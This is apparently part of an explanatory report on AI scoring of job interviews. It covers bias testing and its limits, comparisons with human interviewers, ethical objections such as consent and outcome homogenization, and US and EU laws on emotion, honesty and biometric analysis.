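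The two groups were not well matched. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to describe. The researchers also transcribed the recordings with a small version of Whisper, so transcription errors may explain part of the gap. The result for names is still a useful warning to auditors, because a tool can pass a name-swapping test and still give a group lower scores for how its members speak.

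*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified? (2025)* describes an experiment in which language models scored pairs of interview answers with equivalent content, one phrased confidently and the other cautiously. The models consistently preferred the confident version. This penalises candidates who have learned to speak modestly, whatever their ability.

Results for one model may not hold for its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly? (2026)* tested 14 language models on pairs of résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. A 2024 OpenAI model favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. Résumés can't show how accent affects scores, but the differences between these models are a good reason to repeat a bias test whenever a vendor changes the underlying model.

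### Removing face and voice data or adjusting scores

Developers can try to reduce bias by removing a signal, deleting features that reveal group membership, or adjusting for the group itself. Booth, Hickman and colleagues tested all three methods for bias between men and women in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2021). They collected mock interviews from 733 people, mostly students, and at least three trained raters judged how hireable each person was. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women with almost the same average rating.

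Choosing the top 10 percent by the raters' scores would have given an impact ratio of 1. The table shows the results when models chose instead, averaged over 100 runs. Accuracy is the correlation between the model's ranking and the raters' ranking.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy for women minus accuracy for men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
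| Face and body movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All combined | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| All combined, features adjusted separately by sex | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| All combined, features that reveal sex removed | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Words, features that reveal sex removed | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Dropping face and voice data cost almost nothing. Accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.45, while the impact ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

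The remaining words still carried information about sex. Given one man and one woman at random, a model could tell them apart 73 percent of the time from words alone, compared with 98 percent from all the signals. To remove this information, the researchers trained a model to guess each person's sex, deleted the ten features that helped it most, and repeated this until its guesses were no better than chance. This removed about a third of the word features, 117 of the 125 voice features and all 250 visual features.

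For the combined model, the deletions raised the impact ratio to 0.87 and closed the accuracy gap between men and women. But accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.38. Squaring these figures shows that the model explained 14 percent of the variation in the raters' ranking, down from 21 percent, a loss of about a third. The words-only model lost a similar amount of accuracy, and its impact ratio did not improve. An employer that has already stopped using face and voice data may therefore gain little from deleting more features.

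The adjustment by sex rescales each feature separately for men and women, so a man's pitch is compared only with other men's. It preserved accuracy but did not reduce the accuracy gap. It is also legally risky, because the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting employment test scores by group.

HireVue's group penalty works during training. In its simplest form, such a penalty changes the quantity that the model minimises to

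prediction error + μ(average score of group A − average score of group B)²

A larger μ brings the groups' averages closer together but lets the model's scores differ more from the raters' scores. The finished model applies the same weights to every candidate and does not take the candidate's group as an input.

The impact ratios in the table are less certain than they look because each model selects only about 52 people, the top 10 percent of 524. If a model chose 26 men and 26 women, the ratio would be 1. Choosing three more of one sex and three fewer of the other would lower it to 0.79. Even the words-only model fell below 0.8 in about 30 percent of the runs.

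Models can also magnify small differences between groups. In their other 2021 study, with 511 students, Booth and colleagues found an impact ratio of 1 when they selected the top 10 percent by the raters' hireability scores and 0.70 when they used the model's. For extraversion, the ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.36. They suspect this is partly because the model's scores have a narrower range. Suppose women score 0.1 points higher than men on average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gap is a tenth of a standard deviation. If the model gives nearly everyone a middling score and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.3, the same gap is a third of a standard deviation and matters much more in determining who reaches the top.

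### Comparison with human interviewers

If an employer abandons the software, people will do the screening, and people are biased too. *To Trust, or Not to Trust? (2019)* cites extensive evidence that structured interviews, which standardise the questions or the scoring, consistently outperform unstructured ones. The fair comparison for an AI tool is therefore a structured human interview. A human interviewer can ask a candidate to repeat an unclear sentence, which software scoring a finished recording cannot do.

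The field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel compares human and AI interviewers directly. The jobs were in the Philippines, according to their paper, *Voice AI in Firms (2025)*. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents (2026)*, a review, counts 53,660 applications that went directly to a human or an AI interviewer. The main results were:

- 9.73 percent of applicants in the AI group received a job offer, against 8.70 percent in the human group, or about one more offer per 100 applicants.
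- Applicants in the AI group were 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month.
- In a survey, 3.30 percent of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, against 5.98 percent in the human group.
- Of those who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI.

The abstract of the revised *Voice AI in Firms (2026)* adds that the workers hired were no less productive, and links the gains to more consistent interviews.

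The finding on discrimination is weaker than the others because it relies on applicants' perceptions and covers only gender. Human recruiters judged all the applicants but had conducted only the human-led interviews, which may explain some of the higher scores for AI-led interviews. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the partner firm.

The voice agent had technical difficulties in 7 percent of cases, and another 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. If the technical problems mainly affected people with unusual speech, those applicants could have done worse even while the average improved.

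### Why comparisons by sex and race miss disability

Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 10 people in each group stammer. The tool rejects all 20 of them and advances half of everyone else:

- men's selection rate = 245 / 500 = 0.49
- women's selection rate = 245 / 500 = 0.49
- impact ratio = 0.49 / 0.49 = 1.00

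The result looks perfect, although no one who stammers has advanced. If all 20 were men, the men's rate would be 240 / 500 = 0.48, the women's would be 0.50, and the ratio would still be 0.96. More generally, suppose a tool rejects every disabled person in one group and otherwise treats the two groups alike. If p is the disabled share of that group, then

impact ratio = 1 − p

The ratio drops below 0.8 only if more than 20 percent of the group has the disability in question.

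Adding a disability category would be of limited help. Many candidates with a disability do not disclose it, so they would be counted in the comparison group. The number who do disclose may also be too small to interpret. If only five people who stammer disclose it and one advances, compared with half of the comparison group, the impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. But even if each of the five had an even chance, one or none would advance about 19 percent of the time. Booth and colleagues similarly excluded all six non-binary participants from the larger study because there were too few to analyse.

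Combining all disabilities into one group gives larger numbers but again hides the harm, because the software may affect a wheelchair user and a deaf candidate in unrelated ways. Suppose that among 100 disabled candidates, the tool rejects all 10 who have a speech disability and advances 45 of the other 90. The group's selection rate is 0.45, and its impact ratio against a rate of 0.50 is 0.90.

Comparing each person with themselves is more informative. An employer or vendor can pay deaf people, autistic people, people who stammer and people who have had a stroke to record interviews. It can then score each answer several times: as recorded, with a corrected transcript, with long pauses shortened and, if the product analyses faces, without the facial features. Because the content of each answer stays the same, even a dozen participants could reveal a large effect.

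A good result would not guarantee fair scores for every disabled candidate, because two people with the same diagnosis can speak very differently. The employer still needs to provide an alternative, such as the human-rated interview HireVue offers candidates who decline AI scoring. US law also requires reasonable accommodation, which is at issue in a complaint the American Civil Liberties Union filed on behalf of a deaf applicant.

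## Ethical objections that accuracy does not settle

Even if a vendor corrected every fault described so far, so that its tool predicted job performance well, transcribed everyone equally accurately and treated no group worse than another, several moral objections would remain. Three apply to any automated score, even one based only on a transcript: candidates consent under pressure, they cannot challenge the result, and many employers may rely on the same tool. Two more arise mainly from analysing faces and voices: software can infer things that candidates chose not to disclose, and it can judge them by features they cannot control. Scoring only the transcript largely addresses the last two objections but not the first three.

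### The case for recorded, standardised interviews

An employer that gives up these tools also loses some ethical advantages. In a recorded interview with set questions, every candidate gets the same questions. In an informal interview, one candidate may spend ten minutes talking about a hobby she shares with the interviewer while another answers hard questions.

AI scoring can also be less arbitrary than an interviewer's judgment. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had four professional recruiters score about 1,000 recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of the first answer influenced how they scored the rest. A commercial AI tool that read only the transcripts gave stable scores through the day and scored each answer more independently. When all four recruiters rated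 the same 100 candidates, their scores had a correlation of 0.66. If scores follow a bell curve, about 27 percent of the candidates in the top half of one recruiter's ranking would be in the bottom half of another's.

A recording is also evidence that an auditor can use to score the same answers again or check whether the software transcribed them correctly, provided the employer keeps the file and gives the auditor access. After a phone call, often only the interviewer's notes remain.

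Trained people could rate recorded answers to set questions without automated scoring. The main argument for using software is scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied positions that attracted an average of 2,404 applications each. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every applicant, screening for one position would take about 1,200 hours of work. Few employers would pay for that. The likely alternative is a quick look at a résumé, which gives most candidates no chance to speak.

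### Consent from people who need the job

Vendors and employers often rely on a consent screen. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

1. Consent justifies a practice only if people can refuse at a reasonable cost.
2. Many candidates need the job and expect a refusal to end their application.
3. Their consent therefore does not justify the scoring.

There is some evidence that people go along with a practice they think is wrong. In a survey of 1,919 American job seekers, about 8 percent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*).

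Many others drop out. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Only 40 percent of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68 percent for a live online interview. The live group had only 94 people, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. In a control group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Men and women in that group were equally likely to continue, but women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

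The AI scoring seems to have put off few people. Telling applicants that software would score them lowered completion by 3 points, which could be due to chance, while asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6. In a follow-up survey, 606 people with suitable skills rated recorded interviews 6.6 out of 10 for fairness and live ones 7.8. They also assumed that the employer had invited more people to a recorded interview than it would to a live one, which would make success less likely.

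Avery and colleagues found that respondents who expected fewer interviews elsewhere were no more likely to say they would complete a recorded interview. If need were the main reason people accept these interviews, those respondents should have been more willing. But the invitation was hypothetical, so their income didn't depend on their answer.

Defenders can rightly reply that pressure alone does not invalidate consent. People accept ordinary interviews, and most jobs, because they need money, and few people would call that coercion. Candidates who need money can therefore sometimes consent, but this does not justify rejecting everyone who declines or asking for more than the job requires, such as a face scan for a bookkeeping job.

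The remedy is to offer applicants an equally good alternative. HireVue's option of a human rater qualifies only if applicants who choose it wait no longer than those scored by AI and have the same chance of advancing. An employer can compare the two groups' waiting times and selection rates, though applicants who decline AI scoring may differ in other ways.

### Scores that candidates cannot challenge

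A second argument concerns what happens after a rejection:

1. People are owed reasons they can check, and a way to correct mistakes, when a decision seriously affects them.
2. A score built from hundreds of numbers with no plain meaning provides neither.
3. An employer should therefore not reject anyone on the score alone.

Even if an AI video interview tool is right 95 percent of the time, a rejected candidate cannot tell whether it was wrong about her.

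One could object that human interviewers seldom explain their decisions either, and may not know their own reasons. Software is easier to examine in one respect, because an engineer can delete a sentence from an answer and see how the score changes, but the candidate cannot run that test. The objection shows that employers should explain human decisions better too, but it does not refute the first premise.

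Candidates seem to want a way to respond. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, each person chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems with randomly assigned features. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people would choose a system.

| Change | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
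| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the case after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Candidates can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Candidates get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

A bias audit, the central safeguard in New York City's law, came last, which is understandable because an audit compares groups and does not give individuals a way to reopen their cases.

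An appeal did not matter more to participants when the system wrongly rejected 30 percent of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10 percent, as it should have if people wanted appeals only to correct errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants partly value having a say for its own sake. Participants may also have doubted that a bad system would handle appeals well. They gave up nothing to get these features in the experiment, whereas an actual appeal takes time and may fail.

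These preferences are compatible with the popularity of the AI interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, where human recruiters still made the decisions. People may be more willing to be interviewed by software than to have it decide whether they are hired. Jabarian told Poets&Quants for Execs, in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, that many candidates, especially women, felt less judged and less anxious with the AI.

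Human review takes time. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from the AI-led interviews as from the human-led ones. Review can still benefit the employer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the organisation. But a reviewer who simply agrees with the software corrects no errors, so the reviewer should watch the recording before seeing the score and have the authority to overturn it. Employers could also let candidates see and correct the transcript, which costs little and addresses a known source of error.

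### One vendor, many employers

A mistake by one employer costs a candidate one job. The same mistake in a widely used tool can cost her many. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse this situation, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) names the feared result "outcome homogenization", where the same people meet rejection everywhere. The moral argument has four steps:

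1. Every tool wrongly rejects some qualified people.
2. When employers judge separately, those people can succeed elsewhere.
3. When employers share a tool, the same error follows them from one application to the next.
4. Exclusion from much of the job market is a far graver harm than losing one job, so a shared tool needs a stronger justification.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 percent of them. The chance that all five reject a given person is:

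- with independent errors: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000
- with one shared model that gives the same result each time: 0.1, or 1 in 10

Both arrangements produce about 500 wrongful rejections. Independent errors spread these across hundreds of people, most of whom get through elsewhere, while the shared model's errors all fall on the same 100 people. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none would notice the difference in its own records.

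Bommasani and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of pymetrics, a vendor that scores candidates on short online games. The records covered 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation from the software. Among those who applied to ten, 4 percent received none. As a rough comparison, independent decisions at the software's average rejection rate of 41.8 percent would have turned down about 3 percent of the first group for all four positions and 0.02 percent of the second group for all ten.

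Some of this excess may be justified, because ten careful recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. They compared their data with a study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections fitted the pattern expected from independent decisions. But that study's researchers had made the applications equally appealing, so the firms had little difference in quality to judge. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the excess was error.

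Employers can also point out that one vendor can supply many different models. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant passed at least 52 of them, so total rejection is unlikely for anyone who applies very widely. Under more realistic assumptions, though, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The extra effort falls mainly on applicants the models already tend to reject.

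Greater accuracy is also an incomplete defence. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each employer on its own. If one firm overlooks a good candidate, a second firm that uses the same ranking will repeat the mistake, when it might have noticed her with a ranking of its own.

The evidence comes from games, and pymetrics reused a person's results for up to 330 days. Video candidates usually record new answers for each employer, which gives them another chance. But a model that makes errors on someone's accent will probably do so every time.

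Removing face and voice analysis does not solve this problem. Employers can add an assessment independent of the vendor, and vendors can let applicants retake a test or choose at random between models that are about equally accurate. Changing vendors may help less than employers expect. *Picking on the Same Person* proposes that shared components make outcomes more alike, so two products built on the same language model may make the same errors.

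### Traits the candidate did not choose to reveal

Face and voice analysis raises a privacy objection that grows stronger as the software improves:

1. Candidates are entitled to keep personal facts from an employer if the job does not require them.
2. A face or voice can reveal such facts without the candidate mentioning them.
3. Agreeing to answer questions is not agreeing to these inferences.
4. Making them is therefore wrong even when they are correct.

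*A Replication Study* (2019) reported that machine-learning models could predict sexual orientation from photographs, although researchers disagree about why. If an employer used such a model, a gay candidate could no longer choose to keep his sexual orientation private in an interview. Slurred speech could likewise reveal that a candidate has had a stroke.

Software that detects a candidate's approximate age or accent detects only what any interviewer would see or hear. But software can also detect patterns that no interviewer would notice, and do so for thousands of people. Restricting it to scores for job-related skills only partly addresses the problem, because a model can use a hidden trait to calculate a "communication" score without reporting the trait.

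Switching to transcripts reduces the problem but doesn't end it, since Booth and colleagues found that wording alone often reveals a person's sex. Words can also reveal religion or illness, but candidates have much more control over what they say than over how their faces look. People with and without AI expertise tend to oppose inferences from faces, according to *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*.

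### Physiognomy and features people cannot change

Physiognomy is the reading of character from the body, especially the face. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, trace it from Greek writers of the fifth century BCE to its popularity in the 18th and 19th centuries and its place in Nazi ideology. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that software has revived it. They want lawmakers to ban such systems because they consider fairness and transparency rules inadequate.

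Most critics add that physiognomy is false. An argument that survives accuracy needs different premises:

1. Employers should judge candidates by what they have done or can do.
2. People cannot readily change the shape of their face or the natural pitch of their voice.
3. A score based on these features judges a person by the typical character of people who look or sound similar.
4. Using it is therefore unfair, even if the prediction is right on average.

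In a study of MBA photographs by Guenzel and colleagues, graduates with the most "desirable" fifth of inferred personalities had estimated starting pay 4 to 5 percent above those in the bottom fifth, after controls for race, attractiveness, school and other factors. This makes a true link between face and character less far-fetched. But even if the link exists, someone who has worked hard to become more reliable still has the same face, and therefore nearly the same score. Guenzel made this point to Knowledge at Wharton, warning that employers could overlook personal growth and discourage it. The researchers do not regard their study as support for using such scores in hiring.

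An employer might answer that people do not choose their intelligence or musical talent either, yet an orchestra may hire the better violinist. This example defeats any rule against considering traits that people cannot control. But the violinist plays at the audition, so the orchestra hears the ability itself. A candidate whose jawline counts against her has no equivalent way to show that she is conscientious. The argument still works if its first premise is changed to say that candidates have a right to demonstrate the quality the employer is looking for.

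The comparison with physiognomy does not fit every product. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a 1778 definition by Georg Christoph Lichtenberg that leaves out "all temporary signs of emotions". That definition covers a tool that infers character from bone structure but not one that measures smiles. Stark and Hutson use a broader definition. As quoted in *Facing Identity* (2024), it includes inferring capabilities from "physical or behavioral characteristics". Read literally, their definition would cover a typing test, so it is too broad for a ban.

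It makes more sense to ask whether candidates can change the trait being scored. The objection applies fully to bone structure and natural pitch, even if the candidate has consented and the audit is clean. Most people have some control over their expression, eye contact and speaking pace, but someone with facial paralysis or a stammer may not. If a job requires clear speech, the employer can test it directly, for example by asking the candidate to explain a delivery delay and checking whether listeners understood.

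## Laws that ban face, voice or emotion analysis or require consent

The European Union bans software that infers emotions, Massachusetts bans tests of honesty, and Illinois and Maryland allow face analysis if the candidate agrees to it first. Lawmakers did not base these rules on whether candidates can control what the software measures. An employer should check these laws before paying for a bias audit, because a tool can treat every group alike and still be illegal to use.

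### The European Union's ban on emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, it binds providers and deployers, which here means the vendor and the employer. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a large company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

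A candidate's consent does not lift the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets them narrowly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a tool that looks for burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. A vendor could not make a stress score lawful by presenting it as a wellbeing check.

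The article does not mention job applicants. Two days after the ban took effect, the Commission published guidelines that extend it to recruitment and probation periods, as HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports. The guidelines are non-binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently. That seems unlikely, because the Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work, and an applicant usually has even less power than an employee.

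Whether a score falls under the ban depends on what the software infers and from what data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as data about a person's face, voice or movements. The preamble gives happiness, anger, embarrassment, excitement and contempt as examples. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. Detecting an obvious smile or a raised voice is also permitted, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. A program may therefore record that a candidate smiled eight times but may not turn those smiles into an "enthusiasm" score.

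Personality scores are harder to classify because a lasting trait such as conscientiousness is neither an emotion nor an intention. The ban probably doesn't cover models that predict a trait directly from facial muscle movements, like those that Hickman and colleagues built. It does cover a product that first classifies expressions as emotions and then infers personality from them, even if the recruiter never sees the emotion labels. Interviewer.AI's "emotional state" input would also be prohibited in the EU if the company derives it from the face or voice.

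Under this distinction, an employer can argue that scoring emotional stability from a face is legal as long as the model skips the emotion labels, even though software scored that trait least reliably in repeated interviews. A regulator could answer that a score for how easily someone becomes anxious is an inference about emotion, whatever it is called. Until a court decides, an employer should ask the vendor which intermediate labels the software produces, because the score's name on the dashboard does not determine whether it is legal.

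Scoring only a transcript is much safer because the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. They count typing patterns as biometric, but not the content of what someone writes or says. On this reading, the ban even allows software to infer from a transcript that a candidate felt frustrated with her last manager.

A court that read Article 5(1)(f) alone could extend the ban to emotions inferred from words, because the article does not mention biometric data. The limit to biometric data comes from the Act's separate definition of emotion recognition. The Commission's reading, which applies that limit, fits the rest of the Act better, but an employer can avoid the question by not scoring emotions. A transcript-based score for problem solving infers no emotion, so it falls outside the ban on either reading, although the Act's rules for high-risk systems still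 apply.

Article 5(1)(g) also prohibits using biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other characteristics. It would cover a tool that guessed from a candidate's face whether he was gay.

### Honesty scores and the Massachusetts lie-detector law

Massachusetts law bars employers from subjecting job applicants to a lie detector test or even requesting one. The definition in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 19B* covers polygraphs and any other "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to detect deception, verify truthfulness or give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty of an individual". Because the request itself is unlawful, a consent form does not protect the employer.

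Job applications must also carry a prescribed notice that such tests are illegal. According to Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice*, an employer that omits the notice may have to pay fines, damages of at least $500 per violation, three times any lost wages, and the applicant's legal fees.

In *Baker v. CVS Health*, Brendan Baker used this law to challenge a video interview. He applied to CVS for a supply chain job in January 2021, took a HireVue interview and was not hired. According to HR Dive (2024), his complaint alleged that HireVue used technology from another company, Affectiva, to track expressions such as contempt and smirks, and then gave candidates an "employability score". The complaint also alleged that part of the analysis concerned a candidate's "innate sense of integrity and honor".

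CVS asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, arguing that the omission had not harmed Baker and that the law gave him no right to sue over it. In February 2024 Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments. She reasoned that the notice would have led Baker to view the interview more critically, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants*. The parties settled that July, so the court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector test. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that within two months, the firm that represented Baker filed two new proposed class actions against retailers.

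*Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase* came closer to answering the question. Mozart Saint Cyr had taken a HireVue interview for a job at the bank. In October 2025 Judge Brian Murphy dismissed his lie-detector claim, in an opinion that Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025) quotes at length. Murphy accepted that a HireVue interview could be a lie detector test if an employer used it to assess truthfulness, but found that Saint Cyr had not given enough facts to suggest that JPMorgan did. By the same logic, even an IQ test would probably break the law if an employer gave it because it believed people with certain IQs were deceitful.

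Saint Cyr appealed. At the July 28, 2026, hearing, the appeals judges also seemed to doubt that the tool was a lie detector, according to *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026). Their decision would bind federal trial courts in Massachusetts, so employers there should follow the case.

Two rulings from February 2026 show where the boundary may be. One judge dismissed a suit against AT&T that claimed an instruction to answer honestly was a lie detector test (Manganis, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*, 2026). Another judge, William Young, let a claim against Amazon proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker’s Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026) reports the allegation that Amazon used its Workstyle Assessment to spot "suspicious behavior" such as plagiarism, fabrication or outside help.

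The Amazon case matters for video interviews because a vendor may want to flag answers that candidates read from a script or generate with AI. A flag meaning "this candidate is being deceptive" comes much closer to the statutory definition than one meaning "this passage matches a published text", which describes the answer. Switching to transcripts does not help, because the definition includes written examinations and depends on the test's purpose. An employer in Massachusetts should turn off any score labelled honesty or integrity and record what the remaining scores are for. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* also advises employers to check vendors' marketing for phrases such as "truth verification" and to train recruiters not to talk about detecting deception.

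The risk of omitting the notice is less clear now than it was after *Baker*. Judge Murphy sent Saint Cyr's notice claim to state court because federal courts cannot hear a claim without a concrete injury. In December 2025 a state judge dismissed a group of similar class actions, ruling that applicants had to show tangible harm (Pat Murphy, 2025, *Judge: job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation*). Other judges may disagree, and adding the notice costs almost nothing.

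Federal law also restricts lie detection, though it covers fewer kinds of test than Massachusetts law. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants, and its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices that assess honesty. The federal rules exempt written and oral honesty tests. Software that judged honesty from a tremor in the voice would therefore be risky anywhere in the United States, while judging it from a transcript is especially risky in Massachusetts.

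### Notice and consent for AI interviews in Illinois

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect in January 2020. It applies when an employer asks applicants for a job based in Illinois to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must:

- notify the applicant that AI may analyse the video and assess her fitness for the job
- explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses
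- obtain her consent to the evaluation

The Act does not define artificial intelligence and has no exception for software that scores only words, so employers should assume that it covers transcript-based products. Whether the Act covers live AI interviewers is less certain, because it refers to videos that applicants record and submit.

The Act requires employers to describe only the general types of characteristics the AI uses, even for a system like HireVue's, which could be hard to explain because its features have no plain meaning. An employer could tell applicants that the software transcribes their answers, ignores their face and tone, and compares their words with answers that trained people have rated for teamwork. A notice that only mentions "advanced AI" would not meet the requirement.

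The Act bars an employer from using AI to evaluate an applicant who refuses. However, it does not entitle her to a different interview, so the employer could apparently end her application. Applicants therefore receive information and a formal choice, but are still under pressure to agree.

Applicants can also ask for deletion. Within 30 days of a request, the employer must delete the interview and instruct anyone else who received a copy to delete it too, including any backups. Epstein Becker Green's *Companies Using Video Interviews Beware* (2021) calls this requirement vague and warns that it may conflict with other legal duties. For example, federal rules require many employers to keep hiring records for a year, and longer if someone files a discrimination charge. Deletion can also hurt the applicant, since the recording may be her best evidence that the software misheard her. She may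 want to ask for a copy and consider whether to challenge the decision before requesting deletion.

Since 2022, the Act has required reports from employers that rely solely on AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview. They must record the race and ethnicity of the applicants who advance, those who don't, and those they hire, and send the figures to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity by December 31 each year. The department checks the figures for signs of racial bias.

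The word "solely" leaves a large loophole because the Act does not say how much human involvement is enough. If a recruiter rejects HireVue's low-tier candidates without watching their interviews, the employer could say that a person made each decision. A critic could reply that the recruiter had only the score to go on. The critic has the better argument if the recruiter always follows the tiers.

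The Act also sets no penalty and does not expressly let applicants sue, so it exposes employers to far less legal risk than BIPA does. However, a separate Illinois amendment on AI and discrimination has applied since January 2026.

### Facial templates in Maryland and biometric data in Illinois

Maryland's law, in force since October 2020, is narrower. An employer may not use a facial recognition service to create a facial template during a job interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. A facial template is a machine-readable pattern of someone's facial features. The waiver must give, in plain language:

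- the applicant's name
- the date of the interview
- the applicant's consent to facial recognition during the interview
- whether the applicant read the waiver

The law defines a facial recognition service as technology that analyses facial features and is used for "recognition or persistent tracking" of people in images. Matching an applicant's face to an identity document clearly fits this definition. Measuring smiles may not, because the software does not have to identify who is smiling. But the software usually has to follow points on the face from one frame to the next, which an applicant could call persistent tracking. An employer that analyses expressions should still get the waiver, because getting a signature is much easier than resolving a dispute over the definition.

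BIPA covers more data and has stronger remedies. The written consent it requires has two parts. The company must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long it will keep the data. It must then obtain a written release, which can be electronic. It also needs a public policy for destroying the data once it has served its purpose, and in any case within three years of the person's last interaction with the company. BIPA restricts disclosure to others and prohibits selling or otherwise profiting from the data. (Banks and many other financial institutions are exempt.)

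Consent under the video interview act does not by itself satisfy BIPA. An applicant who clicks "I agree to AI scoring" may not have received the written details about her face scan that BIPA requires, and a BIPA release does not explain which characteristics the AI will score. An employer can put both consents on one screen if the text meets both sets of requirements.

Applicants can sue under BIPA for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, plus legal fees. An amendment in August 2024 limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. Suppose an employer scans the faces of 2,000 applicants without a valid release:

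- negligent violations: 2,000 × $1,000 = $2 million
- intentional or reckless violations: 2,000 × $5,000 = $10 million

The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that a person can be "aggrieved" under BIPA without any injury beyond the violation itself. The Massachusetts judge who dismissed the notice cases in December 2025 read similar wording the opposite way. This difference helps explain why a missing form costs so much more in Illinois.

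The most important open question for interview software is whether BIPA covers face scans that cannot identify anyone. The law lists scans of face geometry without expressly requiring that they identify a person, but its use of the word "identifier" suggests that they must. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law does not cover data that cannot identify someone. That ruling does not bind Illinois courts. A vendor that measures facial muscle movements can cite it as a defence, but an employer would be unwise to skip the release because of it.

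An ordinary voice recording is not a voiceprint, and turning speech into text does not require one. An interview product that analyzes only transcripts therefore has a good argument that BIPA does not apply, unless it also verifies candidates' identity by face or voice. Software that measures pitch and other vocal qualities faces a greater risk of BIPA claims. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a claim that voice-ordering software at a drive-through had collected voiceprints.

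### HireVue's face analysis and the lawsuits that followed

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue. EPIC argued that the company's secret scoring methods were unfair to candidates. It also accused HireVue of deception because the company analysed faces but denied using facial recognition. The deception claim was partly a dispute about words, because many companies use "facial recognition" only for software that identifies people.

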